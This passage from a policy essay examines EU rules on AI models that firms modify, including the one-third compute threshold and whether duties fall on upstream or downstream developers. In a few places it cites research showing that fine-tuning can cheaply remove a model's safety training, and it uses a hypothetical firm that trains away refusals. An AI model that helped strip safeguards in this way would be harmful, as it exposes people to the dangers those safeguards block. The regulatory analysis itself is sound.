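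IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do, but its score shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do. Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The Code may have encouraged this, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

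Developers do act against some customers. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts that broke its policies, including groups involved in scams, covert influence campaigns and cyberattacks. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the espionage campaign described earlier. These examples don't show what share of violations the companies catch.

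Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for breaking its rule against ranking job applicants. That would be half the violators if 2,000 accounts had broken the rule, but only 1 per cent if 100,000 had. The developer could estimate the total from a random sample. If 10 out of 10,000 sampled accounts broke the rule and the service had 100 million accounts, there would be roughly 100,000 violators. Publishing that estimate with the number of bans would let readers work out roughly what share of violators the developer had caught, which they can't do from the number of bans alone.

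The published cases also mostly concern criminals and hostile governments. Customers who in good faith use a model for something it is unfit for are harder to catch. A developer can filter requests for nude images because the request or the picture reveals the violation, but if a clinic drops the nurse's review, its requests look the same as before. A usage policy can forbid unsupervised triage, but to enforce it the developer would need an audit, a complaint or an honest answer from the clinic.

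Contracts are even weaker for models that people can download. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Meta's Llama model. Meta replied that this use broke its policy, but the company could not switch off the researchers' copy.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Firms often modify a model as well as building a product around it. If the modification is large enough, the law may treat the result as a new model with a new provider. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the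 original.

The new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). For example, the provider would add details of its own training data to the existing documents instead of documenting the whole model again. The rule applies only to firms other than the original developer. If the original developer trains its model further, the result is legally the same model, and the developer remains responsible for it.

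A common approximation puts training computation at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens would therefore take about 10^25 operations. The line is one-third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The table applies it to four invented modifications.

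| Modification | Extra computation | Share of the original | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to web search and patient records | No training | 0 | No |
| Training it on a few thousand examples to stop refusing dangerous requests | 10^18 | 0.00001% | No |
| Specialising it in children's symptoms with 2.4 billion tokens | 10^21 | 0.01% | No |
| Continuing its general training with 8.1 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% | Yes |

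The firm that specialises the model in children's symptoms would have to do more than 3,300 times as much training to reach the threshold. But its modification changes who could be hurt and how, and the second modification removes a safeguard that the developer's whole safety case may depend on.

Research on modifications supports this concern. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes studies in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. In another study, further training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The paper also cites research on techniques for improving finished models. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the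 original training. A firm could therefore produce a much more capable model while staying far below the one-third threshold.

Modifiers may also struggle to work out the threshold, because training computation is among the things developers disclose least about. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines give two methods of estimating it, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. If a modifier still can't work out the original model's training computation, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold is set at one-third of 10^25 operations. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, this fallback would be stricter, at a tenth of the true threshold.

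The main argument for the threshold is that it is simple and exempts most firms. Williams and colleagues report that the website Hugging Face hosts more than 900,000 models, many of which appear to be modified versions of others. Regulators couldn't review them all, and most are probably harmless. Other rules also apply below the threshold. Article 25 can make a firm the provider of a high-risk system however much computation it used, and developers of the most capable models have to consider how people might retrain them.

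This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address modified models that are dangerous and have no high-risk purpose. A firm that published a version of a model without refusals, and advertised it for fiction writing, could fall outside both rules. The underlying test might still cover the firm, since removing safeguards can significantly change systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold. The Commission should clarify that the threshold is a presumption and not the whole test. As of early December 2026, it does not seem to have published a revised threshold.

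### Whether to put the duty upstream or downstream

Williams and colleagues at GovAI examine three ways to deal with risky modifications. Governments could place duties directly on downstream developers, defined as anyone who modifies another company's model. They could instead require upstream developers to limit the risks of modification. Or they could make no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and general negligence law.

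Placing duties on upstream developers is attractive because they are few and have money, expertise and control over access. They can test what fine-tuning would do before they offer it, screen customers' training data, limit how much a customer may change, and withdraw access. Some already do several of these things. They can also leave a larger safety margin. For example, if a model scored 40 per cent on a test where 50 per cent marks a higher risk tier, and likely modifications could add 12 points, the developer should treat the model as having reached that tier before letting customers modify it.

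There are serious objections, however. An upstream developer can't predict every modification, and most of these controls don't work on a model that people have downloaded. A developer responsible for whatever its customers do might ban modifications altogether, which would hurt a firm trying to make a model better at recognising symptoms in children. It might also store and inspect far more of its customers' data. And if only upstream developers have duties, a regulator can't act directly against a firm that deliberately removes a safeguard. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the developer itself isn't allowed to do.

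Placing duties on the firms that modify a model would close those gaps, and these firms usually know the most about what the modification is for. But there are many of them. One Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A start-up may be unable to afford a full safety assessment, and it may not know that its training has weakened a safeguard it can't inspect.

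Negligence law has an advantage for unknown uses because lawmakers don't have to name a danger beforehand. A court can decide afterwards whether a developer took reasonable care. But the injured person has to prove what went wrong inside a product they know little about, and by then the harm has already happened.

Williams and colleagues favour guidance for everyone, duties for upstream developers and, if these prove insufficient, narrow rules for downstream developers. They sketch a test under which a downstream developer would have duties only if it had modified a regulated model and either knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had another reason to think the risk might be unacceptable. It would then have to register with the regulator and show that it had kept the risk acceptable.

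Of the firms in the earlier table, this test would cover the one that trained away the refusals, even though it used only 10^18 operations. It probably wouldn't cover the firm specialising in children's symptoms, unless that firm had reason to expect unacceptable harm. That is a much better result than the one-third line gives. The test's main weakness is that it would miss a firm that damages a safeguard without noticing, because that firm has neither acted knowingly nor had a reason for concern. Requiring firms to rerun a short set of the upstream developer's safety tests after any fine-tuning would catch many such cases with little extra work.

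Williams and colleagues would wait before introducing downstream duties, partly because they found surprisingly few verified cases of harm caused by a modified model. Waiting is sensible only if someone can trace harm back to a modification, which is often impossible at present. They suggest borrowing a rule from EU food law that requires each business to record who supplied a product and whom it then supplied. Applied to AI, the rule would require a software firm to record which model it used and how it changed the model. If several products gave children bad advice, investigators could check whether those products were all built on the same model. Governments could introduce this rule now, since it requires little more than good records.

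None of these options covers people who use a model unchanged for a purpose its developer excluded. The manager who pastes 40 CVs into an assistant hasn't modified the model and has probably never read the usage policy. A developer could reach that manager in a way that a chemical supplier can't. When someone asks the assistant to rank applicants, it could display a notice that nobody has tested it for this. People ignore many warnings, but this one would at least appear before the manager used the ranking.
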